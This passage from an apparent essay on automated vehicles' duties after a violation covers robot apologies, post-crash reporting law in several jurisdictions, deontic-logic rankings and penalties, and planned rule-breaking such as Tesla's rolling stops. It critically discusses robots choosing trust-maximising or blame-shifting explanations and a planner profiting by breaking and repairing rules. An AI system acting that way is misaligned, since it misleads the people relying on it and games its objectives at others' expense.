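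A robot's apology might also restore too much trust. Suppose a hospital robot takes one delivery in ten to the wrong room and nobody has fixed the fault. If its apology persuades a nurse to stop checking the deliveries, she will miss mistakes she would otherwise have caught. In a trust-repair experiment, this apology would count as a success. Harland and colleagues warn that too much trust can lead people to rely on a system in ways that put them at risk. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin has a related worry about work like his own. He worries that artificial emotions, which are designed to encourage people to become attached to machines, may detach them from reality.

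People can also lose trust in a car's driving when the driving itself has not changed. In *What did my car say?* (2025), a simulated driving study with 232 participants, people rated an automated car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though it drove the same way.

Research on blame shows why maximising trust is a poor design goal. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study of a navigation task in which explanations that blamed outside factors repaired trust best. Nagy cites other studies in which robots did better by accepting the blame. A robot designed to inform people would give the true explanation rather than whichever one earned the most trust.

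The usual reply to the objection is that the useful parts of an apology do not require feelings. Harland and colleagues argue that an apology, besides offering comfort, gives the other person information and brings the offender's behaviour back into line with what others expect. A robot can do both without claiming to be sorry, by giving a true account of what happened and then behaving differently. The woman at the crossing could learn that the car had braked late, how to reach the company and who would pay for her treatment. The company could then correct the fault.

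This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it means accepting that the robot's message is not a full apology, and it changes who has the duty of reparation. Ross's duty applies to someone who has done wrong, so if a machine cannot do wrong in the moral sense, the duty must belong to the people or company responsible for it. The robot can make part of the amends on their behalf, such as by giving an explanation. If the woman wants someone to accept blame, a person from the company can do that. The law separately requires particular people to report a collision and help the injured.

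### What trust does and does not settle

On Ross's account, the duty comes from the past wrong, not from the benefits of repairing it, so the small effects in the meta-analysis do not justify leaving an injured person without an explanation or compensation. A false denial would not fulfil the duty even if it restored trust completely.

Experiments can help designers choose between honest responses. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, and avoiding further distress is a good reason to prefer one response to another. It also found that generally trusting people are more receptive to apologies, and it suggests that robots should assess how trusting a person is. That assessment might reasonably affect how a robot phrases its message, but a sceptical person has the same claim to compensation as a trusting one.

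The participants in these experiments were also mostly the robot's partners in a task, and their losses were usually minor. An injured pedestrian is not deciding whether to work with the car again, so her trust in it is a poor guide to what she should receive.

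## Who must stop, report and help after a collision

On one view, many of the duties that follow a collision must fall to people and companies, because the car can do little for an injured pedestrian beyond stopping, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

A human driver must stop, report the collision and help anyone injured. When lawmakers divide these duties among the vehicle, its owner, its operator and its manufacturer, all of them may comply with the law and still leave the injured person without help.

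### Five American states

Utah Code's *Duties following crashes involving motor vehicles equipped with an automated driving system* (2025) applies if the system was engaged. The vehicle must stay at the scene when the state's general accident law requires it, as far as its ability to reach a minimal risk condition allows. The owner, or someone acting for the owner, must report the crash. An owner who is not on board must also ensure that the people involved, or a police officer who asks, can immediately get the vehicle's registration details and the insurer's name and phone number.

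West Virginia Code's *Duties following crashes involving fully autonomous vehicles* and Nebraska Code's *Crash or collision; duties* (2019) divide these duties in much the same way. Louisiana Revised Statutes' *Reporting an accident* (2019) covers only commercial vehicles and requires the operator to contact the police.

Georgia keeps the human driver's duties. Georgia Code's *Accidents Involving Operation of Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) treats certain duties from five other sections as satisfied if the vehicle stays at the scene as the law requires and the vehicle or its operator promptly gives the local police the required information.

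| Statute | The vehicle's part | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Utah Code | Remain at the scene, within its ability | Owner, or someone acting for the owner |
| West Virginia Code | Remain at the scene, within its capability | Owner, or someone acting for the owner |
| Nebraska Code | Remain at the scene and otherwise comply with the state's accident sections | Owner, if capable, or someone acting for the owner |
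| Louisiana Revised Statutes | Remain at the scene (commercial vehicles only) | Operator, or someone acting for the operator |
| Georgia Code | Remain at the scene | Vehicle or operator |

In all the states except Georgia, the statute provides that the vehicle "shall remain", but the section doesn't name a person who must keep it there. Nobody can prosecute a vehicle, so if a car drove away from the crossing, a court would have to look elsewhere in the law for somebody to hold responsible. The wording is more useful to engineers because it describes a behaviour they can build.

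None of the five sections mentions first aid. American hit-and-run laws commonly require drivers to give injured people reasonable assistance, such as arranging transport to a hospital. If Georgia's listed duties include this one, a car fulfils it by staying at the scene while someone contacts the police. In Nebraska, the duty falls on the vehicle if the state's accident sections include it, and the vehicle can do little more than call for help.

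### Reporting to the federal regulator

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, separately requires some companies to report certain crashes to it. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers manufacturers and operators named on an attached list. The order applies if an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was engaged at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

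A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if anyone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the company must also report a crash if any vehicle needed towing. The collision at the crossing would qualify even if the woman refused to go to hospital. The five days include weekends, so a company that learned of the collision on a Tuesday would have to report it by Sunday.

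Companies must include less serious crashes involving an automated driving system in a monthly report, due by the 15th of the following month. If the car had only scraped the stalled van, its company would have to report the crash even if the damage was less than $1,000.

A company has notice of a crash once it receives information about it from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. It may have to report a crash even if its vehicle didn't touch anything. For example, if the automated car brakes hard after the cut-in and the two vehicles behind it collide, the company must report the crash if anyone alleges that the braking contributed, even if nobody has established who was at fault.

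When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, each may assume another has reported the collision. The order normally accepts one report, but it makes each company independently responsible for making sure someone files it. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

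These reports help the regulator find defects, but they don't help the woman much right away. The order doesn't require the company to contact her, and the company may ask NHTSA to keep parts of its written account confidential. The order also expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. NHTSA is considering new voluntary guidance on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists "Post-Crash Behavior" among the possible chapters. The public can comment until July 2027.

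### California's notices of noncompliance

A police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light has no driver to ticket. California addressed this in 2024 with a law known as AB 1777. The resulting section of the California Vehicle Code (2025) lets officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they observe an alleged traffic violation by a vehicle in autonomous mode. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech.

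This secondary duty can arise without a collision, but if no officer sees the car run the light, the manufacturer has no notice to pass on. The notice records only an allegation. It creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the officer leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration and insurance documents. If the driving presented a clear danger of injury, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the manufacturer's deadline to 24 hours. But the overview identifies a weakness in that the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on manufacturers to hand over the evidence against themselves. Another weakness it identifies is that the rules set no penalty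 for a notice, whereas a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, a suspended license.

The DMV can now also limit the size of a company's fleet, its hours or the area it serves. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits after claims that Cruise had misrepresented a 2023 collision in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

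California also requires companies to send it their crash reports in the federal format, and this duty will continue even if the federal one ends. Since July 2026, companies have had to staff an emergency phone line and answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The need for quick answers was clear during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

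One of the new powers could conflict with the duty to stay at the scene. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies must direct their vehicles to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. If officials closed the streets around the crossing, there would be reasons for the car that hit the woman both to stay and to leave. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention lets the police release a driver from the scene, and a designer could treat an order from officials as the same kind of permission. But an automatic message to a whole fleet might not include an exception for a car with somebody lying in front of it.

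### UN Regulation No. 185

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. They include UN Regulation No. 185, which sets conditions for approving new vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still describes the regulation as a draft. The regulation becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

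The regulation applies to manufacturers, who must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system complies with traffic rules. They must also fit a device that stores safety-relevant data, and monitor and report on how their vehicles perform after sale. Japan's representative explained, in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), that the regulation relies more on a manufacturer's safety management and reporting than on tests with fixed pass marks.

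In a proposal for draft guidance, SAE, an engineering standards body, separates collisions during testing from those on the road after approval, according to summaries published by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). After a collision during testing, the manufacturer would have to analyse the cause and, if the system played a part, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. For collisions after approval, the manufacturer's monitoring and reporting duties would apply, taking into account the law of the country where the collision happened.

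A British proposal lists "stop after collision" among the instructions that police or other road-safety officials might give a vehicle. The manufacturer could comply by intervening remotely or by letting the official drive. This concerns a car that somebody tells to stop, not one that must stop on its own because it has hit a pedestrian.

The regulation's term for the final stopped state is a "mitigated risk condition". In September 2026, British officials submitted a paper that gives collisions as one reason for entering this state and lists the obligations that follow it as an open question. A manufacturer may therefore know what it must report to the authorities before anyone has settled what its car must do for the people at the scene.

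### Germany and Britain

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires vehicles that drive without a driver to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres remotely. When a vehicle goes into its minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact the occupants and start whatever measures traffic safety requires. The woman at the crossing is not an occupant, so the duty to contact occupants does not cover her. Protecting her from oncoming traffic would count as a safety measure, but it is less clear that talking to her or calling an ambulance would.

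Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 relies on a licensed company instead. For journeys with nobody on board who could take over the driving, it provides for an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, which plainly include collisions. The wording is broad enough to include calling an ambulance, but ministers must set the details in regulations.

### When nobody is there to help

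Suppose the car hits the woman at two in the morning, with no passengers and nobody else in the street. In Utah, the car would stay at the scene, and its owner would report the crash and provide insurance details. The company would have five days to inform NHTSA. All three could comply while the woman lay in the road, because the rules described here don't clearly make anyone responsible for calling an ambulance at once, keeping other traffic away from her, or staying in contact until help arrives.

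The vehicle could have these duties because it is already at the scene. It can stop, switch on its hazard lights and contact the emergency services within seconds, even if the company's staff are busy with other calls. But if only the vehicle has these duties, nobody can be blamed when its software fails. The vehicle might also not detect the collision.

A remote operator can do more of what a driver would do. She can ask an injured person where it hurts, describe the scene to an ambulance dispatcher and ask a passer-by to help. The law can also hold her to account. But she needs a working connection and enough time, which she may not have when many cars need attention at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. It would be unfair to blame her if the company had given her too many vehicles to watch. California also accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff, so she may be working abroad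 and unable to get to the scene.

The company is the strongest candidate for the legal duty. It decides how many operators to employ, whether to keep staff nearby who can attend a crash, and what the car does when nobody answers. It can also pay. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to show that they can meet court judgments for injuries and damage their vehicles cause. The main worry is that a company might protect itself first, for example by having a lawyer approve what the operator tells the woman. The duty therefore works best with a deadline and a record that the authorities can check.

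Even if the company is responsible, it can divide the work between the vehicle and the operator, and Chan and colleagues' directed obligations can represent this division. For example, the vehicle would stop and open a voice link, and the operator would call the ambulance. If the operator did not respond within, say, 15 seconds, the vehicle would make the call itself. The British officials working on Regulation No. 185 similarly suggest considering requirements for what a system should do when it does not get the remote support it expects.

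Designers would also have to specify what counts as help. "Give reasonable assistance" is too vague for a machine, and no software can carry out all of it. Engineers can build, and regulators can test, a system that must contact the emergency services within 15 seconds, send them the location and keep the line open. That duty is narrower because it leaves out the hands-on care a driver could have given.

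Until the ambulance arrives, an injured person depends on passers-by for care. Germany's criminal code requires anyone at the scene of an accident to give what help they reasonably can, but most American states impose no such duty on strangers.

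## Can a ranking or a penalty replace a secondary duty?

Suppose the law requires a car to return to its lane after it crosses a solid line, and to stop and call an ambulance after it hits someone. The car's designers could write each of these duties as a separate rule. Supporters of ranking think this is unnecessary, because a ranking of outcomes already determines what is best once the car has broken a rule.

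### What an order over outcomes implies

Their argument rests on a definition from the best-known family of logics for conditional duties. Under this definition, "B is obligatory, given A" is true when B holds in all the best outcomes in which A holds. According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), Hansson, van Fraassen, Lewis and others held that secondary duties require this kind of ranking of outcomes by how good they are.

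Suppose the designers rank it best that the car never crosses the line, worse that it crosses and returns, and worst that it crosses and stays out. Once the car has crossed, the best outcome still available is that it returns. By the definition, it ought to return, although nobody wrote a rule about returning.

In the other direction, Calegari and colleagues proved that a list of simple conditional duties can be converted into an ordering of outcomes without losing any of the duties. They use a compact notation for conditional preferences, such as preferring red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Their example is a town that forbids dogs, requires a fence around any house that has a dog, and requires every fence to be white.

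*A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (2020) notes that Prakken and Sergot considered a ranking essential for secondary duties, while Carmo and Jones concluded that it is not. The paper suggests that treating some facts as settled produces a ranking anyway. A car's planner treats the car's present position as settled whenever it computes a path, because every path starts there. If the car is over the line, the planner can't choose a path on which the car never crossed it.

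### Two seconds or six

Suppose the car has swerved over the solid line to avoid the van's driver. The oncoming lane is empty, and a slow tractor is some way ahead in the car's own lane. The car can go back behind the tractor, spending two seconds over the line in total, or it can stay out for six seconds, pass the tractor and save ten seconds of travel time. Its designers have ranked avoiding collisions first, obeying the solid line second and making progress third.

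| Measure for the solid line | Return after 2 seconds | Stay out for 6 seconds | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed or not | 1 | 1 | Stay out |
| Furthest distance over | 0.8 metres | 0.8 metres | Stay out |
| Time over the line | 2 seconds | 6 seconds | Return |

If the designers measure only whether the car crossed, staying out and returning tie, and progress breaks the tie in favor of staying out. The best outcomes in which the car has crossed are then those in which it stays out, so by the logicians' definition it *ought* to stay out. An order over outcomes always implies some duty, but whether that duty is the right one depends on how the designers measure a violation.

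It also depends on where the rule ranks. The car can pass the stalled van only if progress ranks above not crossing the solid line. But then saving ten seconds by passing the tractor also outweighs any amount of time over the line, so the car stays over it even if the planner measures how long it has been there.

This problem arises in Halder and colleagues' example of a broken-down vehicle, where progress ranks above staying in lane. A strict comparison would select the path that makes the most progress, which never returns to the lane. The planner rejects that path only because it sorts progress into intervals, and the path falls into the same interval as the one that returns. A designer could similarly compare progress in 30-second steps. A five-minute wait behind the van would then count, while a saving of ten seconds usually would not. But choosing 30 seconds means deciding how much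 delay justifies staying over the line, and a rule about returning would make that decision explicit.

### Reporting a collision

Suppose the car stops beside the woman after the collision at the crossing and switches on its hazard lights. In one version it also calls an ambulance, and in the other it doesn't. The car's position and speed are the same at every moment in both versions, so every measure based on its movement gives them the same score. A ranking or set of weights built on those measures therefore can't place the version with the call above the other.

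The ranking may not even make the car stop. In Halder and colleagues' example, every collision scores 1, however severe. Once the car has hit the woman, all the paths that don't hit her again tie on the collision rule. Progress is next in the ranking, so the car drives on. The example's three rules only illustrate the method, and a designer could easily add one about stopping, but would first have to realize it was needed.

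For the planner to take the ambulance call into account, the designer has to add a rule such as "after a collision, call an ambulance within 15 seconds" and a measure of violation such as the number of seconds late. This works in a ranking because the planner scores each rule separately. If two plans break the collision rule equally, the planner compares them on the other rules, where only the plan that includes a timely call satisfies the new rule. The new rule has to rank above progress, however, or the car might delay the call to save time.

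The same addition fails if the designer joins the rules into one formula:

G(no collision) and G(collision → F≤15s call)

The collision makes the whole formula false, whether or not the car calls. Robustness doesn't separate the two cases either, because the usual robustness of two rules joined by "and" is the lower of their scores. If the collision scores −1, a prompt call 0.2 and a missing call −0.6, the joined formula scores −1 with or without the call. As *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) points out, improving one part of such a formula raises the total only if that part was the single worst. The call would change the score only if failing to call scored worse than the collision.

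*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination from CaTL+ Specifications* (2022) combines the scores differently. Its measure rises whenever any part improves, and the sign still shows whether the whole formula is true. With this measure, a car following a joined formula can have a reason to call. But the further a part's score is above the worst one, the less it counts, so the call would add least to the total after the most serious collisions. Halder and colleagues object to measures that average the parts. In their example, a severe violation of −100 and a rule that is barely satisfied at 0.1 average about −50, which hides how bad the violation was.

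A designer could also join the rules with "or". Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, tries this by giving the compensation operator a meaning in temporal logic. "A ⊗ B" is true if A always holds, or if A fails at some moment and B holds then or later. If A is "no collision" and B is "call", the formula is false only for a drive with a collision and no call afterwards. It is true both for a drive without a collision and for one with a collision followed by a call, so it doesn't rank the first above the second. Governatori considers a compensated violation legal but less ideal than no violation, and a true-or-false formula cannot express that difference.

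### Exceptions in a single ranking

A single ranking of outcomes handles exceptions worse than it handles secondary duties. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) develops an objection by the philosopher John Horty. In his example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you ought to. In the standard logic, these two duties imply that people ought not to serve you asparagus.

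The same thing happens at a red light. Suppose the car ought to wait behind the stop line, but ought to move past it if an ambulance is behind. Under the ranking, the car waits in all the best outcomes overall, and moves in all the best outcomes that include an ambulance. If one of the best outcomes overall included an ambulance, it would also be among the best of those with an ambulance, so the car would have to both wait and move. This is impossible, so none of the best outcomes includes an ambulance. The ranking therefore implies that there ought not to be an ambulance behind the car, and a planner that followed it might take a detour to avoid meeting one.

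Parent's solution ranks outcomes separately by how good they are and by how normal they are. When judging how good an outcome is, he does not count a general rule as broken if the agent obeys a more specific rule that overrides it. A car that goes through a red light to make way for an ambulance therefore does as well as one that waits at an ordinary red light.

He also needs a way to tell an exception from a secondary duty, since a secondary duty should not cancel the original breach. His test is whether an agent could obey the general rule while the condition of the specific rule holds. A car can wait at a red light with an ambulance behind it, so making way for the ambulance can be an exception to the rule against running the light. In Forrester's example, "if you kill, kill gently", the condition is killing, and nobody can obey "do not kill" while killing. The specific rule is therefore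 a secondary duty, and the killing still counts as a violation.

The test applies to the wording of the rules, which a ranking of outcomes alone does not include. Parent calculates rankings from an explicit list of rules, so the rankings organise the list without replacing it.

### Penalties as prices

Penalties can encode secondary duties too. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) gives each norm a weight, and its agent makes the decision with the lowest total weight of broken norms. Suppose crossing the line has weight *p* and failing to return has weight *q*. The total weight is *p* if the car crosses and returns, and *p* + *q* if it crosses and stays out. A car that has crossed therefore does better by returning, however small *q* is.

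That agent considers only norms, but a robotaxi also earns money. Let *B* be what it gains by crossing the line and *c* what it loses by returning promptly, for example because it has to slow down. Its options are worth:

- not crossing: 0
- crossing and returning: B − p − c
- crossing and staying out: B − p − q

If *c* is less than *q*, the car returns whenever it has crossed, as its designers intended. But it also crosses whenever:

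B > p + c

Suppose crossing gains 4 points, the penalty for crossing is 1, returning loses 0.5 and the penalty for not returning is 100. The car gains a net 2.5 points each time it crosses and returns, so it does this at every opportunity. Raising the penalty for not returning to 1,000 doesn't change this, because the car always returns. Only a higher penalty for violating the primary norm, or a repair that loses more points, can deter the first violation. In this example, the penalty for crossing would have to be at least 3.5 points, and higher on trips where crossing gains more.

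Adding up penalty points treats a repaired violation as though it had been permitted. Governatori uses an invented privacy law to show why the law separates the two. The invented law forbids an organisation to collect personal information without a court order, but excuses the violation if the organisation destroys the information before looking at it. The organisation may collect medical information only if it is permitted to collect personal information. If it illegally collects both and then destroys the personal information, it has made up for that violation. But it never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was still illegal. A total of penalty points doesn't record whether an action was permitted or was a violation that was later repaired.

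Strict priority stops the car from breaking a rule for profit. If the planner compares violations first and considers profit only when they tie, it ranks not crossing above crossing and returning, whatever the profit. Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty then doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies every total penalty by the same factor. A large enough weight on violations can have the same effect as strict priority. In Neufeld's small Pac-Man game, agents trained in the two ways behaved identically. But to find a large enough weight for a robotaxi, its designers would need to know the most it could ever gain by breaking the rule.

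Strict priority works only if the original violation still counts as a violation after the repair. If the specification treats crossing and returning as full compliance, as Governatori's "or" formula does, then crossing and returning ranks equal to not crossing, and the car crosses because that is more profitable. The car also needs a lawful option, even if only to wait. Strict priority doesn't prevent what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which an agent creates an exception so that no violation occurs.

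### A test with forced violations

A ranking can replace a duty to return if it measures how long the car is over the line and gives the rule against crossing it enough priority over whatever the car gains by staying out. It can replace a duty to report only if someone writes that duty into it, and the result is still a secondary duty, in a different notation. The remaining dispute is over which method leaves fewer gaps when designers use it for a whole traffic code.

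The best remaining argument for ranking is that it covers violations nobody foresaw. If a car skids on ice and ends up facing the wrong way on a motorway, no written duty may apply, but a ranked planner can still compare the available paths and choose the one that breaks the important rules least.

The best argument for explicit duties is that people can check them. A lawyer who compares a list of duties with Article 31 of the Vienna Convention will notice if the duty to notify the police is missing. The same omission is much harder to spot in a ranking, because the planner treats notifying the police and not notifying them as equally good.

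An experiment could distinguish between these views. Two teams would receive the same traffic code. One would write a ranking with no rules triggered by a violation, and the other would write explicit secondary duties. The two resulting planners would then drive the same simulated scenarios, each starting just after a forced violation. The car might be 0.8 metres over the line with its own lane free, or stationary beside an injured pedestrian. Some scenarios should involve violations that neither team had prepared for.

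The researchers would record how long each car took to comply again, which further rules it broke, and whether it stopped and called for help. People outside the two teams should choose these measures in advance, because scoring only the time over the line would favour a ranking that minimises that time. Both planners should also receive correct information about what has happened. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish the best decision given an agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts, and a car that didn't know it had hit someone would fail the test because it lacked information, not because of its planner.

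The teams should also run the scenarios without forcing a violation, to measure how often each car commits one on its own. Otherwise, a car that regularly crossed the line to gain an advantage and returned promptly would get an excellent score.

No existing study compares a ranked planner with one that has explicit secondary duties. Halder and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the Vienna group tested secondary duties only in games. If the ranked planner did as well as the planner with explicit duties in the unforeseen scenarios, designers would need explicit duties only for actions such as reporting, which no measure of movement includes. If the ranked planner often stayed over the line or drove away from the pedestrian, designers would need explicit duties for driving as well.

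## Should a vehicle plan to break a traffic rule?

An automated car can break a rule by mistake, or because its designers decided in advance that it should. Designers who rank avoiding collisions above a traffic rule have made that decision for cases where the two conflict. Sometimes a written exception makes an otherwise illegal manoeuvre lawful, as when a British driver crosses a solid line to pass a stationary van. People disagree about what the car should do when no exception clearly applies.

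Suppose a child runs into the road too close to a car for it to avoid her by braking alone, and the pavement beside the car looks empty. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, discussed this case in a 2018 consultation on automated vehicles. The Road Traffic Act 1988 forbids driving on a footpath, but a court cannot convict a driver who proves that he did it to save life or meet a similar emergency. The Highway Act 1835, which applies in England, also forbids it and has no explicit exception, so swerving would break that act even if the 1988 act excused it. The commissions thought that no prosecutor would bring a case under the 1835 act, and added that a human driver who failed to swerve might be guilty of careless or dangerous driving.

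### The case for planned breaches

A car that never leaves the road has fewer ways to avoid the child than a human driver. Some developers told the commissions that this was acceptable, because a developer whose car braked and obeyed every road rule would have met its duty of care. The commissions doubted this, citing a United Nations resolution under which automated vehicles should try to tolerate other people's errors safely, which may take more than obeying the rules.

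Strict obedience can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. In a narrow, blocked street, an ambulance may be able to pass only if the car in front mounts the kerb. The Highway Code advises drivers making way to "avoid" mounting the kerb, which is weaker than a prohibition. A car programmed never to mount it might hold up the ambulance.

A car that stops whenever it is unsure can block the road too, as Waymo's robotaxis did during the San Francisco power cut. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) attributes this to confusion over the lack of working traffic lights, so the robotaxis may not have needed to break a rule to continue.

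Planning also allows time for review. A human driver has a fraction of a second to decide whether to swerve onto the pavement to avoid a child, while designers can simulate the swerve thousands of times and show a regulator the conditions under which the vehicle would make it. The developer FiveAI proposed a public, machine-readable "Digital Highway Code" that would specify when a car may mount a pavement or pass defective traffic lights. The commissions thought such a code might be desirable but extremely hard to write, because many exceptions are unwritten and depend on drivers' common sense and prosecutors' discretion.

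### The case against

Manufacturers would be deciding when their own vehicles may break the law, and they have commercial reasons to be permissive. Transport Systems Catapult, a British research agency, warned in the Scottish Law Commission's analysis of the responses that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit as companies competed for customers. Charles Fox, who studies how automated cars and pedestrians interact, reported informal talks with a car maker whose brand is associated with assertiveness. The company had shown some interest in making its cars behave assertively towards other road users.

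Other people also rely on cars to obey traffic rules. Pedestrians walk beside fast traffic because they expect cars to stay off the pavement, and Transport Systems Catapult wanted a ban on swerving partly to protect that confidence. It also expected that swerving would extremely rarely be the best choice on streets with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. The car's sensors may not detect someone coming out of a garden, and the kerb could make the car hard to control.

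A real collision resembles the commissions' example. In January 2026 a child in Santa Monica, California, ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and a Waymo robotaxi hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo supplied these figures and used its own model to estimate the human speed. If they are right, fast braking achieved much of what a swerve is meant to achieve, without endangering anyone on the pavement.

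Similar doubts apply to speeding out of danger. The engineering company Amey gave the example of a car overtaking a lorry travelling at 56 mph on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the outside lane. Suppose the car has to gain 30 metres before it can pull in. At 70 mph, the legal limit, this takes 4.8 seconds and 150 metres of road. At 79 mph, the speed at which a fixed penalty becomes appropriate under police guidance, it takes 2.9 seconds and 103 metres, ignoring the time spent accelerating. But a car braking at 6 m/s² from 70 mph can stop in about 82 metres. In this example, the car has room to brake whenever it has room to escape by speeding, though the traffic behind might make braking dangerous.

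People disagree most about whether a vehicle should edge through pedestrians. Fox argues from game theory that if everyone knows a car will always stop, people will step in front of it every time and it will make no progress. In one trial, pedestrians deliberately obstructed automated minibuses about once every three hours. Edging forward deters people, however, only if there is some chance that the car will actually touch someone. The commissions say a driver should never edge through a group gathered around a casualty in the road. A car that could not recognise such a group might drive at the people helping the woman at the crossing.

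### Why necessity fits a program badly

A person who raises a defence of necessity argues that breaking the law was the only way to prevent a greater harm. English judges have been wary of a general defence of necessity. The commissions cite Lord Bingham's speech in *Hasan* (2005) for the worry that it would encourage defendants to call their own law-breaking reasonable. In practice, drivers who break a minor rule for safety depend largely on prosecutors not bringing a case. Courts have also accepted that a police constable may direct people to disobey traffic regulations when this is reasonably necessary to protect life or property.

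The defence is meant for someone who faces an emergency and has no good lawful choice. A human driver who swerves around the child fits that description. The engineer who wrote the swerving rule faced no emergency and may have written it a year earlier. She also had lawful alternatives that the driver lacked, such as making the car pass parked vehicles more slowly. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British charity, likewise argued that designers should program the car to avoid situations where it would need to speed. It also found it hard to see how a manufacturer that had deliberately programmed a car to break the law could escape liability for a collision.

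A court would also have to decide whether to judge the car's single act or the programmed rule behind it. The necessity defence concerns one act on one set of facts, but the rule applies to every car in the fleet. The rule might save a child in each of ten cases and injure someone on a pavement in another, and the injured person would have little reason to accept the other ten cases as an excuse.

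Necessity could arguably still excuse a planned breach, because the emergency happens when the car acts and a court should look at the facts at that moment. A rule that allowed swerving only when a collision was imminent, braking could not prevent it and the pavement was clear would closely match the usual elements of the necessity defence. Planning a breach does not in itself make it wrong. Fire services plan to exceed speed limits long before any particular fire, but they have written exemptions, so they don't have to argue necessity after each journey. A manufacturer should likewise seek approval in advance. Unlike a driver in an emergency, it has time to do so, and if it can describe its conditions precisely enough to program them, it can describe them to a regulator.

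### Germany's rule on continuing a journey

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then sends data about the situation and proposes manoeuvres to its technical supervisor, a person who decides whether to approve one. The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

London's Metropolitan Police took a similar view in the British consultation, arguing that a car should always obey the law and leave any deviation to the person in charge of the car. This works when the car is stuck behind a van, because it can wait a minute for an answer. It does not work in the case of the child, because the car has to act before anyone could reply. An ambulance stuck behind the car is a harder case, because a 30-second wait might matter to the patient.

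### What people would allow

The commissions asked about pavements, speeding and edging through pedestrians. Their analysis gives these counts:

| Deviation | Respondents | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass | 124 | 70 (56%) |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 (52%) |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic moving | 124 | 46 (37%) |
| Exceed the speed limit within police tolerances | 123 | About half |
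| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 30 |

These respondents chose to take part, and many were insurers, developers, law firms or road-safety groups, so the percentages do not measure public opinion. Around 60 strongly opposed edging, and one called the question "crazy".

The RAC, a British motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists in January 2019 about letting automated cars speed within police tolerances. For safety, such as to overtake quickly and avoid a collision, 85% would allow it, while 75% would allow it to avoid braking sharply at a lower limit and 68% to keep traffic flowing. Disability Equality Scotland asked a much smaller group, and 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, said that automated cars should never mount pavements.

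The two polls covered different manoeuvres, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The motorists would mostly benefit from the deviation they were asked about, while many of the disabled respondents would be at risk from theirs. A regulator that consulted only drivers would probably allow too many deviations.

Speeding is also harder to define than the polls suggest. In an American experiment that the commissions describe, 52 programmers wrote code to count the speeding violations in the record of a single drive of just over an hour. Their programs found between 0 and 932 violations. The programs differed mainly in how much excess speed they allowed and how they separated one offence from the next. Two manufacturers could therefore both promise never to speed and still build cars that behave differently.

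### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla programmed some of its cars to break a traffic rule. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a "rolling stop" function in Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system, let them pass through all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The function worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was sufficient, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a full stop.

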